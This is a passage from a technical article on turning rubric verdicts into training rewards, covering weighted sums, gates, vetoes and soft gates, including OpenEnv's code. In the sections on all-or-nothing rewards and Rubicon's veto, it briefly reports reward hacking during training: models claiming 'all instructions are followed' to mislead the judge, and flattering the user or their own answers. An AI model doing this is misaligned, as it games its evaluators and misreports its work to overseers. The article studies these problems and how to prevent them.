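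If all eight attempts fail a criterion, its weight rises to 1.01, but it adds nothing to any attempt's score and so provides no training signal. The scores also depend on the other attempts in the group, which makes them unusable as benchmark results. A criterion that attempts rarely meet may also be unimportant. For example, a greeting requirement that the agent often misses could get more weight than a privacy requirement that it usually meets.

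*MetaRubric* (2026) addresses this by starting from the rubric author's priorities. Every criterion belongs to one of four severity classes, each with its own base weight, and training multiplies that weight by an adjustment. Each prompt has its own criteria, so any single criterion has too few errors to adjust its weight reliably. Criteria of the same severity that play the same role therefore share an adjustment. Limits on the weights preserve the rubric's order of priorities.

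The evidence for CompoWorld's weighting is encouraging but limited. In the team's comparison, the run with changing weights started lower on the evaluation set (about 0.63 against 0.68), overtook the other run around step 50, and led by about 0.76 to 0.67 at step 140. But on eight outside benchmarks, the whole reinforcement learning stage improved on supervised fine-tuning by only 1.2 points on average, and the score on a banking benchmark fell slightly.

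### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

A criterion's influence on the total depends on its weight and on how much its score can vary. In the coding example, the style score can only be 0.6 or 1.0, so with a weight of 0.3 it changes the total by at most 0.12. The test score can change the total by the full 0.7. The ratio of their largest possible effects is therefore nearly 6 to 1, although the stated weights are 7 to 3.

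The same problem is harder to notice when a judge does the scoring. Fan and colleagues ask a judge whether an answer meets a criterion and record the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No". A score of 0 means that "Yes" and "No" are equally likely, and a large positive score means that "Yes" is far more likely. They define a criterion's gain $\Delta_k$ as the average score of answers that actually meet it minus the average score of answers that don't. The criterion then influences the reward in proportion to $w_k\Delta_k$.

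With Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the judge, the gains on the labelled dataset PointRubric averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion whose gain is one standard deviation above average therefore has roughly two and a half times the influence of one whose gain is one standard deviation below, even though both have the same weight. The problem remains with yes/no verdicts. Their gain is the judge's acceptance rate for answers that meet the criterion minus its acceptance rate for answers that don't, so it shrinks whenever the judge makes mistakes.

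Fan and colleagues show how this can reverse a ranking. Take two answers, $i$ and $j$, judged on $K$ equally weighted criteria, and let $Y_{ik}$ be 1 if answer $i$ really meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. Let $S_i$ be the number of criteria that $i$ meets and $\bar\Delta$ the average gain. The difference between their rewards is exactly

$$R_i - R_j = B_{ij} + G_{ij} + E_{ij}$$

with

$$B_{ij} = \frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K}, \qquad G_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk})$$

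$B_{ij}$ is the difference that would remain if all gains were equal. $G_{ij}$ is the effect of unequal gains, and $E_{ij}$ collects the judge's deviations from its typical scores.

Suppose there are three criteria. On the first, the judge gives 10 if an answer meets it and −10 if it doesn't, a gain of 20. On each of the other two, it gives 2.5 or −2.5, a gain of 5. Answer $i$ meets the two low-gain criteria and answer $j$ meets only the high-gain one, so $i$ should win. The average gain is 10, so $B_{ij}$ is 3.3, but $G_{ij}$ is −6.7. As a result, $j$ wins by 3.3, even though the judge makes no mistakes and always gives its typical scores.

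When Fan and colleagues rescaled every criterion so that all gains were equal, the reward ranked answers less accurately, even though they used the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. Their strictest measure is the share of groups in which the reward puts every pair of answers in the right order. For Mistral-7B on PointRubric, it fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. For Qwen3.6-27B, a stronger judge, it fell from 36.99% to 21.95% on a second dataset, RubricHub-6. Rescaling sets $G_{ij}$ to zero, but it also divides each criterion's noise by its gain. On a criterion with a gain of 5, a random deviation of 5 then counts for as much as meeting the criterion.

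Their own remedy, which needs no labels, is to limit extreme scores. For each group of answers, they pool all the scores on all the criteria and split them into a low cluster and a high cluster, choosing the split that keeps scores closest to their cluster's median. They then clip every score to the range between the two medians before averaging. In the three-criterion example, the medians are −2.5 and 2.5. Clipping changes the 10 to 2.5 and the −10 to −2.5 and leaves the other scores unchanged, so $i$ now has the higher average, 0.83 to −0.83.

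Clipping raised the share of perfectly ordered groups in all four combinations of judge and dataset, but sometimes by very little:

| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Gains equalised | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30% | 70.26% | 77.22% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87% | 12.39% | 16.11% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89% | 79.14% | 85.37% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99% | 21.95% | 42.12% |

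Switching to the better judge helped far more than clipping did. Most of clipping's benefit seems to come from limiting the high scores. Of 1,964 groups, clipping at both ends ordered 1,007 correctly, and clipping only the high scores ordered 1,004 correctly.

The effect on training was larger. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing tasks, using Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The model scored 43.3 on WritingBench before this training, 45.8 after training on raw scores, and 52.2 after training on clipped scores. The comparison omits plain yes/no verdicts, so it doesn't establish that clipping would improve the many rubric methods that use them.

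PointRubric assigns 3 points to hard requirements and 1 to soft ones. Fan and colleagues ranked the answers by their true totals under those weights, then tested whether applying the same weights to the judge's scores reproduced the ranking better than equal weights did. Across ten combinations of judge and scoring method, the official weights did better in four, worse in four and equally well in two. Fitted weights beat equal weights in nine. So even when a rubric's official weights define the correct ranking, they may not be the best weights for the scorer, because the judge's gains distort them.

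All these experiments define the better answer by counting or adding up the criteria it meets. They test whether a scorer recovers that total from an imperfect judge, not whether meeting some criteria should make up for failing others.

### Estimating quality instead of adding points

Exams have long had a similar problem, since two pupils can get the same number of questions right without being equally able. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, treats each question as evidence about a pupil's ability. Yazdani and colleagues apply it to rubrics and call this Rubric Response Theory.

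Each answer has an unknown quality $z$. Each criterion has a difficulty $b_k$ and a discrimination $a_k$, which sets how sharply the chance of meeting the criterion rises with quality. That chance is

$$P_k(z) = \Phi\big(a_k(z - b_k)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. An answer whose quality equals the difficulty has an even chance. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, given a starting assumption that quality follows a bell curve around zero. A small network predicts $a_k$ and $b_k$ from the prompt and the text of the criterion, and training keeps updating it as the policy changes.

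Suppose there are three criteria with difficulties −1, 0 and 1, discriminations of 1 and a bell curve with a variance of 1. The model gives a reward of about 0.34 to an answer that meets the two easiest criteria and about 0.25 to one that meets the two hardest. A sum with equal weights gives both two thirds. The second answer gets less from the model because it fails the easiest criterion, which a good answer would very probably have met. Among answers that meet only one criterion, meeting the hardest gives a higher reward (−0.25) than meeting the easiest (−0.34).

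This method separates answers that a sum would leave tied, but it replaces the rubric author's judgement of importance with a statistical estimate. If the hardest criterion is giving the correct drug dose, the author might want an answer that meets it to rank first, whichever easy criterion it misses. The method also assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, which is doubtful for a rubric that asks for both completeness and brevity. Meeting one more criterion always raises the reward, so an answer can still make up for missing one criterion by meeting others.

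Yazdani and colleagues trained three small models on four sets of prompts and measured the share of criteria each model met. Compared with GRPO using an ordinary weighted sum, the method scored 1.7 percentage points higher for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.1 points higher for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.2 points lower for Qwen3.5-2B. With one training run per condition, the two smaller differences could easily be chance, and even the 1.7-point gain would be more convincing with repeated runs.

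The reduction in judge calls may be the more useful result. After each verdict, the method can estimate which remaining criterion would be most informative about the answers in the group, and ask the judge only about that one. With half the criteria judged this way, Qwen3.5-4B scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with every criterion judged. On the medical and science prompts, the method cut the time per training step by 24% to 29%.

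### What OpenEnv checks

In the April 2026 version of OpenEnv's code, `WeightedSum` checks on creation that the number of weights equals the number of scorers and that the weights add up to 1, to within one millionth. Three weights of 0.333 therefore raise an error, while three of `1/3` don't.

The class doesn't check the range of the scores or clip their weighted sum. Suppose an author gives tests a weight of 0.7 and a custom clarity scorer a weight of 0.3, but forgets to divide the judge's rating by ten. A program that fails every test but is rated 7 for clarity then gets a total of 2.1, more than the 1.0 for a program that passes every test but is rated 1. The 2.1 goes into training unchanged.

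The class doesn't check the signs of the weights either, so weights of 1.3 and −0.3 pass because they add up to 1. Requiring a total of 1 makes penalties awkward to write. The insulin rubric has 22 positive points, and its weights add up to 12 after the penalties. Dividing the weights by 22 gives a total of 0.55, which the class rejects. Dividing by 12 passes the check, but a perfect reply then scores 1.83. The simplest fix is to reword each fault as something to avoid, make its weight positive and divide all the weights by 32.

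The class also can't detect weights in the wrong order. If the author lists tests before style but writes the weights as 0.3 and 0.7, both checks pass. B then scores 0.97, C scores 0.85 and A scores 0.72, just above the 0.70 that D and E get for tidy code that does nothing.

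## Gates and sequences: order, thresholds and what a failed check cancels

A weighted sum gives D and E zero only if style has no weight, and then tidiness stops counting for A, B and C too. A gate avoids this. Given a score $s$ and a threshold $\tau$, it returns

$$g_\tau(s) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } s \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{if } s < \tau \end{cases}$$

A score exactly at the threshold passes, and a passing score keeps its value. A gate at 0.5 turns 0.49 into 0 but leaves 0.5 and 0.9 unchanged.

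By itself, a gate changes only the score inside it. A sequence lets a failed check cancel other scores as well. In OpenEnv's version, an answer that gets through all the scorers $f_1, \dots, f_n$ without a zero receives the last one's score:

$$S(y) = f_n(y) \prod_{i<n} \mathbf{1}[f_i(y) \neq 0]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. The earlier scorers therefore determine whether the answer can earn anything, and the last one determines how much.

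If a compile gate comes before the sum 0.7 × tests + 0.3 × style, E scores 0 and D scores 0.30. Adding a second gate between them that requires at least half the tests to pass lowers D to 0 as well. A, B and C keep their scores of 0.88, 0.93 and 0.65. B still beats A because the gates don't change how tests are weighted against style among the answers that pass.

### Product, minimum, group and priority

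Multiplying the scores is the right rule when the quantities scale one another. If an agent extracts 80% of the entries in a document and gets 90% of those right, it has correctly extracted 72% of the entries. But products shrink as criteria are added, so an answer that scores 0.9 on each of ten criteria gets only 0.35. The scores also have to be non-negative, since two scores of −1 multiply to 1.

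Taking the minimum of the scores suits a goal that is only as good as its worst part, such as a program that must work on three operating systems. But improving any other part earns nothing, so a policy gets no credit for fixing the Windows version while the Mac version is worse.

A group whose criteria must all hold suits requirements that are useless separately, such as calling the right function and passing the right arguments. A group can also be one term in a weighted sum, as in ProRubric, the method proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Each ProRubric group covers one phase of a professional protocol and earns its combined weight only if all its criteria hold. On the insulin question, suppose that safety monitoring (7 points) and the advice to consult a doctor about doses (4 points) form a group. A reply that omits only the dosing advice then scores 11/22 (0.50) instead of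 18/22 (0.82), and adding that advice earns 11 points instead of 4.

Strict priority order compares answers on the most important criterion first and uses the next one only to break ties. It suits cases where no amount of one quality, such as speed, can make up for a lack of another, such as correctness. It produces a ranking, which weights can reproduce if each score has only a few possible values. For the coding task with ten tests, weights of 0.6 for compiling, 0.36 for tests and 0.04 for style are enough, because one more passing test adds 0.036 and perfect style adds at most 0.016. But D then gets 0.64, possibly for an empty file, so a benchmark that should give D zero still needs a gate.

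In this table, the group contains "compiles" and "passes every test":

| Answer | Product | Minimum | All must hold | Place under strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1st |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 2nd |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3rd |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4th |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5th |

The product and the minimum give the same results here only because no answer has two scores strictly between 0 and 1. An untidy program that passes half the tests would get 0.3 from the product and 0.5 from the minimum. If the group also required perfect style, all five answers would get zero.

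### Which requirements deserve a gate

A gate suits a minimum standard below which the rest of the answer has no value. When Gunjal and colleagues asked a model to write rubrics, their instructions defined an essential criterion as one whose "omission invalidates the response", which, taken literally, describes a gate. But their reward put essential criteria into a weighted sum, where four optional criteria at 0.3 each outweigh an essential one at 1.0.

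The check also has to be reliable, because one wrong verdict can wipe out the answer's whole score. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tell their judge to look for a "gatekeeper" only among rules it can verify without opinion, such as a word limit, a required format or forbidden content, which excludes "be creative" and "write clearly". This restriction makes sense for gates in general. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has a similar category of critical violations, including repetitive text and inconsistent use of language, which its scorer handles separately from ordinary criteria.

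Some requirements, such as the safety of medical advice, are essential but hard to judge. A gate is risky for these, but so is a sum that lets good organisation make up for a dangerous dose. One option is to gate on the clearest part of the requirement, such as whether a dose exceeds a stated maximum, and score the rest with a weighted criterion.

### How OpenEnv's code behaves

The April 2026 version of OpenEnv's code implements the two rules as the classes `Gate` and `Sequential`, and the August 2026 documentation describes the same behaviour. Running the five coding answers through the installed version is a useful check before relying on it.

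`Gate` follows the formula above, with a default threshold of 1.0. An author who forgets to set the threshold in `Gate(TestsPassRubric())` therefore requires every test to pass. A default gate around the style scorer changes A's score from 0.6 to 0.

A threshold of exactly 1.0 can also reject a perfect answer, because computers store most decimal fractions approximately. Suppose a gate contains a `WeightedSum` with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an answer gets 1.0 on all three criteria. Added in that order, the weights come to 0.9999999999999999. They pass `WeightedSum`'s own check, but the score is below 1.0, so `Gate` returns 0. If the weights are in the order 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the total is exactly 1.0 and the answer passes. A threshold of 0.999 avoids the problem.

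`Sequential` starts with a result of 1.0 and runs each scorer in turn. If a score is 0.0, it immediately returns 0.0. Otherwise, it replaces the result with the new score.

First, a sequence doesn't multiply the scores of its stages. Suppose a test gate with a threshold of 0.5 is followed by the style scorer. C fails half its tests but still clears the gate, and it gets 1.0 because it is tidy. A passes all its tests and gets 0.6. An author who expected the test and style scores to be multiplied would have predicted 0.5 for C and 0.6 for A.

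A scorer that never returns zero also has no effect in a sequence unless it comes last. The style scorer returns either 0.6 or 1.0, so it has no effect in the middle of a sequence.

Only an exact zero stops the sequence. If a judge rates an answer 0.05 for safety and the next scorer gives it 0.9 for quality, the total is 0.9. Negative scores don't stop the sequence either, as with the chess loss. Putting the safety scorer inside a gate with a threshold of 0.5 fixes both problems, because `Gate` turns both 0.05 and −1 into 0.0.

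NaN ("not a number"), which some numerical libraries return for 0/0, passes through both classes. In Python, NaN is neither less than a threshold nor equal to zero, so neither check catches it. One NaN in a GRPO group makes the group's average NaN.

An empty sequence returns 1.0, so if a program builds the sequence from a settings file that lists no checks, every answer gets full marks.

### A gate before, inside and after the sum

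A gate's position determines what its failure cancels. The OpenEnv tutorial's complete coding environment correctly puts the compile gate before the sum. A shorter example, meant to show how to print the component scores, misleadingly puts the same gate inside a sum with weights of 0.2 for compiling, 0.5 for tests and 0.3 for style. A third arrangement, with the gate after the sum, might appeal to an author who wants compilation to determine the final score.

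| Answer | Gate before the sum | Gate inside the sum | Gate after the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| E | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

Inside the sum, the failed gate removes only its own 0.2, and E keeps 0.30 for style. Deleting `Gate` here would not change any score, because the compile scorer returns only 0 or 1 and a gate with a threshold of 1.0 leaves both values unchanged.

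When the compile gate comes after the weighted sum, the gate supplies the final score. D's weighted sum is 0.30, which isn't zero, so the sequence continues to the compile gate and returns that gate's 1.0. The scorer still computes the weighted sum, but for any nonzero sum the final score depends only on whether the code compiles.

Both mistakes produce a scorer that looks plausible. With the gate inside the sum, the five answers are in the same order as with the gate before it, except that D and E are higher. With the gate after the sum, a developer might think the perfect scores mean the model is doing well. Answer E distinguishes the first mistake from the correct arrangement, and answer D shows the second mistake most clearly.

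### The jump at a threshold

Suppose the author adds the tutorial's test gate at 0.5, and the task has 100 tests. A tidy program that passes 49 of them gets 0. One that passes 50 gets 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Passing the other 50 adds 0.35, or 0.007 per test, so the 50th test raises the score about 93 times as much as the 51st.

Some tests are flaky, meaning the same program can pass on one run and fail on the next. One flaky test in a hundred moves a weighted sum by 0.007, but with a gate it moves the score by 0.65 when the program is at the threshold. A gate on a judge's rating has the same weakness. If repeated ratings of one answer range from 0.65 to 0.75, a gate at 0.7 gives that answer zero on some runs and most of the marks on others.

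Raising the threshold makes the jump bigger. At 0.9, a tidy program's score goes from 0 to 0.93 when it passes one more test. Lowering the threshold shrinks the jump, but even a gate that requires only one passing test out of 100 produces a jump to 0.307, mostly from style. An author can remove the jump by multiplying the weighted sum by $(T-0.5)/0.5$ whenever $T$, the share of tests passed, is above one half. This factor is a kind of soft gate that rises from 0 when half the tests pass to 1 when they all do.

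A jump in the score is appropriate if the requirement has a sharp cutoff. Code either compiles or doesn't, and a form with a 500-word limit will reject 501 words. Passing half the tests is usually an arbitrary threshold, since a program that passes 50 of 100 is hardly more useful than one that passes 49.

### Running cheap checks first

Early gates also save money. Suppose a policy produces 1,000 programs, 60% of them compile, and half of those reach the test threshold. A clarity judge placed after both gates runs 300 times instead of 1,000.

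For three scorers with costs $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, where the first passes a share $p_1$ of answers and the second passes a share $p_2$ of those it receives, the expected cost per answer is

$$c_1 + p_1 c_2 + p_1 p_2 c_3$$

If the compile check takes 1 second, the tests take 20 and the judge takes 5, the average is 1 + 12 + 1.5 = 14.5 seconds per answer, compared with 26 seconds if every check runs.

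The tutorial's own environment wouldn't save those 20 seconds, because it runs the code and the tests and stores the results in the observation before it calls the scorer. To save the time, the author has to run the tests inside the scorer, or have the environment skip them when compilation fails. If the tests run inside the scorer and also count towards the final sum, a real test suite would run twice, because the tutorial creates one test scorer for the gate and another for the sum, and `Sequential` doesn't share results between them. The repetition is harmless in the tutorial, where each test scorer only divides two stored numbers.

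As long as every scorer before the last is a gate, changing the order of the gates doesn't change the result, so cost can decide it. For two independent gates $a$ and $b$, running $a$ first is cheaper when

$$\frac{c_a}{1-p_a} < \frac{c_b}{1-p_b}$$

The denominator is the share of answers that the gate rejects, so the cheaper check doesn't always go first. A check that costs 1 and rejects 2% of answers has a ratio of 50, while one that costs 10 and rejects half has a ratio of 20. Running the more expensive check first costs 10.5 per answer on average, against 10.8 for the reverse order. Dependencies override this rule. For example, code has to compile before it can be tested.

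These savings come from answers that fail a check before reaching the judge, so they shrink as the policy improves. Once 95% of programs compile and 90% of those reach the threshold, the judge runs 855 times per 1,000 answers. That is nearly three times the first day's rate, so a training budget based on that day's judge calls would be too small.

A `WeightedSum` runs every scorer whatever the others return, so putting a gate inside one saves no computation. It runs judges at the same time, whereas `Sequential` waits for each to finish before starting the next. Five judges that each take two seconds need about two seconds in a sum and up to ten in a sequence. When a sequence stops early, the skipped scorers produce no new scores, so a log may show old ones from a previous answer.

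### All-or-nothing rewards

Three of the projects on Darktex's list of influences, AdvancedIF, OpenRubrics and Rubicon, let a failed check override other merits in different ways.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the simplest rule, which is that an answer succeeds only if it meets every criterion in its rubric. The benchmark tests how well models follow complicated instructions. It has 1,645 conversations, each with a rubric written by human experts, and the rubrics average six to ten criteria depending on the category. He and colleagues also used the rule as a training reward, giving 1 for meeting the whole rubric and 0 for anything less. This training raised the success rate of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from 51.4% to 58.1%.

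Rewarding the share of criteria met gave 53.6%, and an equal mix of that share and the all-or-nothing reward gave a reported 55.7%. The all-or-nothing reward scored highest, but this isn't clear evidence that stricter rewards are better, because the benchmark counts exactly what that reward trains for. The share-based reward beat it by 64.4% to 56.4% in one of the three categories, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation. The mix's overall score is also inconsistent with its category scores of 55.7%, 53.3% and 49.5%, which average 52.8% and would put it last instead of second.

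He and colleagues suggest that the reward based on shares may be noisier because the judge makes mistakes on individual criteria. But the all-or-nothing reward depends on the same verdicts, and a single wrong rejection reduces it to zero. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent. A perfect answer to a rubric with ten criteria then gets the all-or-nothing reward only 60% of the time, while its share-based reward still averages 95%. The judge therefore has to be accurate. He and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on expert verdicts, which raised its agreement with human labels from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, on a scale from 0 to 1.

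The same arithmetic affects benchmark results. If a model has a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it will meet all ten in a rubric only 35% of the time. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports both the share of AdvancedIF answers that meet every criterion and the share of criteria met across all answers. With both figures, readers can tell a model that narrowly misses from one that fails badly.

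In an all-or-nothing rubric, failing any added criterion cancels the whole reward. In early training runs by He and colleagues, the model wrote remarks such as "all instructions are followed" that could mislead the judge. They added two criteria to every rubric, one against such self-evaluation and one against answers that break off before the end. They report, on qualitative evidence, that this solved the problem and that the remarks and overlong answers came back when they removed the criteria.

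### Vetoes and gatekeepers

Rubicon, the system described in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), gives partial credit on ordinary criteria but lets a few serious faults veto the whole reward. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues at Ant Group and Zhejiang University looked through early training runs for answers with suspiciously high rewards and found recurring tricks. Later runs therefore checked each answer for two of them: opening with praise for the user's question and praising the answer itself. An answer that does either gets no credit, however well it meets the other criteria.

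An excellent answer that opens with "This is a great question" loses its whole score. Such a harsh penalty makes sense in training, where the model can easily learn to leave the sentence out, but less sense in a benchmark, where it would hide how good the rest of the answer was. Huang and colleagues call the filter deterministic, but they print it as a prompt for a language model, so it can make mistakes like any other judge.

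They report that the check prevented sudden spikes in reward and allowed longer training. Across seven benchmarks, mostly of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, the average score of Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 65.29 to 70.50. They didn't test the veto separately, so that gain reflects the whole system, including more than 10,000 rubrics and two stages of training.

*CARE* (2026) writes the same idea as a product. If $r$ is the ordinary rubric reward and each $s_j$ is 1 when the answer respects a rule against reward hacking and 0 when it doesn't, the reward becomes

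$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \prod_j s_j$$

Every factor is 0 or 1, so a single violation sets the reward to 0, and otherwise $r$ is unchanged. The formula also makes it easy to add a veto in software that has no sequence class.

A veto can cancel some rewards and leave others in place. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, a response earns partial credit for meeting positive criteria and a separate reward for a correct final answer. A confirmed pitfall cancels both. Training also includes a reward for using the right format, which the veto apparently doesn't affect. This lets a policy learn the format while its answers are still bad, but a vetoed response can still have a total reward above zero.

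OpenRubrics's gatekeeper is an instruction in a judge's prompt, with no code to enforce it. The prompt instructs the judge to pick the most important objective rule as the gatekeeper, assess two answers on every criterion, and name a winner. It never states that an answer that breaks the gatekeeper rule must lose, so the judge, which Liu and colleagues trained on example verdicts, decides whether it does. The intended behaviour is closer to strict priority than to a gate, because the judge still has to choose a winner if both answers break the rule.

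In one OpenRubrics example, the user asks for a character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other judges prefer a longer answer that breaks the limit, but the OpenRubrics judge checks the limit first and picks the answer that respects it. In another example, the user asks whether capturing carbon dioxide from the air is a significant financial venture, and wants a quotation and its publication date. The judge picks the right answer, but it chooses as its "most objective" rule that the answer must state a clear view on the investment. Checking that rule takes some interpretation, unlike checking whether the answer contains a date.

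Liu and colleagues report that their reward model beat others of similar size by an average of 6.8% in the first version of the paper and 8.4% in a revised one. As with Rubicon, these figures measure the whole method, including how it generates and filters rubrics, not the gatekeeper step alone. To enforce a paragraph limit, a rubric author can count the paragraphs in code and put that check in a gate before the judge runs.

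## Choosing between sums, gates and groups: what controlled comparisons found

Isolating the effect of a rule such as Rubicon's veto requires training copies of one model on the same prompts and criteria, and changing only the rule that turns verdicts into a reward. Three studies come close to this design. Their results on hard gates conflict, but in each study some other rule beat the plain weighted sum.

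### A sum of verdicts against one overall rating

The first version of Gunjal and colleagues' paper, from July 2025, compared two ways of using a rubric. In one, the judge decides each criterion separately and a formula adds up the verdicts. In the other, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, which the scorer rescales to between 0 and 1.

The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts in one set of runs and about 20,000 science prompts in another. GPT-4o-mini was the judge throughout. The medical models were tested on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

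| Training reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Rating with no rubric | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Sum, rubrics by o3-mini | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Sum, rubrics by GPT-4o | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Overall rating, rubrics by o3-mini | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Overall rating, rubrics by GPT-4o | 31.9% | 36.6% |

The overall rating beat summing in all four comparisons. On HealthBench its lead was 5.5 points with o3-mini's rubrics but only about 2 with GPT-4o's, so summing's disadvantage depended a good deal on which model wrote the criteria. The science results are noisier, with standard deviations of 2 to 5 points across four evaluations of the same model, which is about the size of the gaps between the two methods.

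Gunjal and colleagues think the judge does better because it can weigh the criteria differently for each prompt, while the formula uses fixed weights. Another possible reason is the wording of the pitfalls, rather than the adding itself. The formula gives pitfalls a positive weight, which makes sense only if an answer meets the criterion by avoiding the fault. But the prompt used to generate the rubrics specified pitfalls beginning "Does not mention" or "Recommends", which both describe faults. One pitfall in their medical example is that the answer does not mention the risks of correcting a patient's acidosis too fast. A judge that takes this literally will mark the criterion as met when the warning is missing, and the omission will raise the score. A judge that gives one overall rating doesn't have to mark each criterion as met or unmet, so it can use the label "Pitfall" to mark the answer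 down. Pitfalls made up 13% of the medical criteria and about 15% of the science ones, so this could account for some of the gap.

In the version published at ICLR in 2026, Gunjal and colleagues report that the best rubric method beat rubric-free ratings by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. Their first version reported 28% and 13%, so the medical gain held up but the science gain roughly halved.

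For an overall rating, the judge also gives one number instead of the seven or eight needed for the sum, but that number doesn't show which criterion lowered an answer's score.

### Soft gates for criteria that depend on others

Suppose a user with a normal potassium reading asks whether low potassium is causing their leg cramps. One criterion gives credit for explaining that the reading is normal, and another for concluding that low potassium is unlikely to be the main cause. In a weighted sum, an answer that calls the reading dangerously low but still reaches the right conclusion earns full credit on the second criterion, despite its faulty reasoning.

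*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines false credit as points that a criterion adds or subtracts when the condition that makes it count is missing. Its remedy, GEAR, records which criteria depend on which and reduces the score of a criterion whose prerequisite looks doubtful.

The dependencies form a graph. Before training, a language model reads the prompt and its rubric, without seeing any answers, and labels the links between criteria. The code then removes links until no criterion depends on itself through a loop. A HealthBench rubric ends up with 11.5 criteria and 10.9 links on average. Each link has a retention factor $\lambda$, the share of the dependent criterion's score that survives if the prerequisite definitely fails:

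- 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, where the dependent criterion still has some value by itself
- 0.2 for a strong prerequisite, as in the potassium example
- 0 for an activation link, where the dependent criterion applies only if the other one holds

The judge gives each criterion a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, which GEAR treats as the probability that the answer meets it. Working from the prerequisites downwards, GEAR then computes an adjusted score

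$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where $\text{Pa}(i)$ is the set of criterion $i$'s direct prerequisites. A criterion with no prerequisites keeps its score. Each factor in the product is an average of two cases: the prerequisite holds and everything survives, or it fails and only $\lambda$ survives.

If a prerequisite scores 0.3 and a dependent criterion strongly linked to it scores 0.9, the factor is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44$ and the adjusted score is $0.9 \times 0.44 = 0.396$. A weak link would give 0.648 and an activation link 0.27. A hard gate at 0.5 would give 0, and a plain sum would use the full 0.9.

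A criterion's adjusted score is used to adjust the scores of later criteria that depend on it. If a third criterion also scores 0.9 and strongly depends on the second, its score is multiplied by $0.396 + 0.604 \times 0.2 = 0.517$ and drops to 0.465, even though the judge gave both criteria 0.9. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores. The method reduces to a plain weighted sum if every retention factor is 1, and to hard gates if every retention factor is 0 and the judge gives yes/no verdicts.

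Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on each rule, using three runs per rule. They used an 8-billion-parameter judge for training and a larger one for the final evaluation. WritingBench covers long-form writing, and PLawBench covers legal case analysis.

| Rule | HealthBench | WritingBench | PLawBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 66.4 |
| Hard gates | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
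| Soft gates | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |

The order was the same for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with averages of 66.6, 64.1 and 73.9. The average for each rule varied by less than one point between runs. The order also held under each benchmark's own evaluation method. The HealthBench result is strong support for soft gates because the models trained on a sum scored lower even though the benchmark's official score is itself a weighted sum. One possible explanation is that when a small judge credits a criterion but rejects its prerequisite, the credit is often a mistake.

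Several ablations suggest that the links matter. When Lv and colleagues connected criteria at random, the average fell to 65.6, slightly below the plain sum's. Sensible links with one shared retention factor averaged 70.0. Raising every factor to the fourth power, which made the suppression much stronger, gave an average of 68.0.

In the most practical of these tests, Lv and colleagues wrote each prerequisite into the wording of the criterion that depended on it, then used a plain sum, so training needed no graph. Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.9 with this method, a gain more than half as large as the one from soft gates. A rubric writer could do the same by hand, changing "concludes that low potassium is unlikely to be the cause" to "explains that the reading is normal and, on that basis, concludes...".

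The poor result for hard gates needs careful interpretation. Lv and colleagues looked at pairs where the judge gave both the prerequisite and the dependent criterion at least 0.5, and measured how much of the dependent score each rule kept. Hard gates kept 19% and soft gates 27%. Both figures look too low. If a criterion's only prerequisite has passed, a hard gate should keep nearly all of the dependent score, and the soft formula should keep at least half. About 70% of dependent criteria have just one prerequisite, so failures further up the graph could explain the figures only if they were very common. On 300 cases with human labels, soft gates kept a more plausible 65%, but hard gates still kept only 23%. Whatever the reason, the hard gates in this experiment removed most of the credit they should have kept. This is weak evidence about how a single gate would perform around a reliable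 check, such as whether code compiles.

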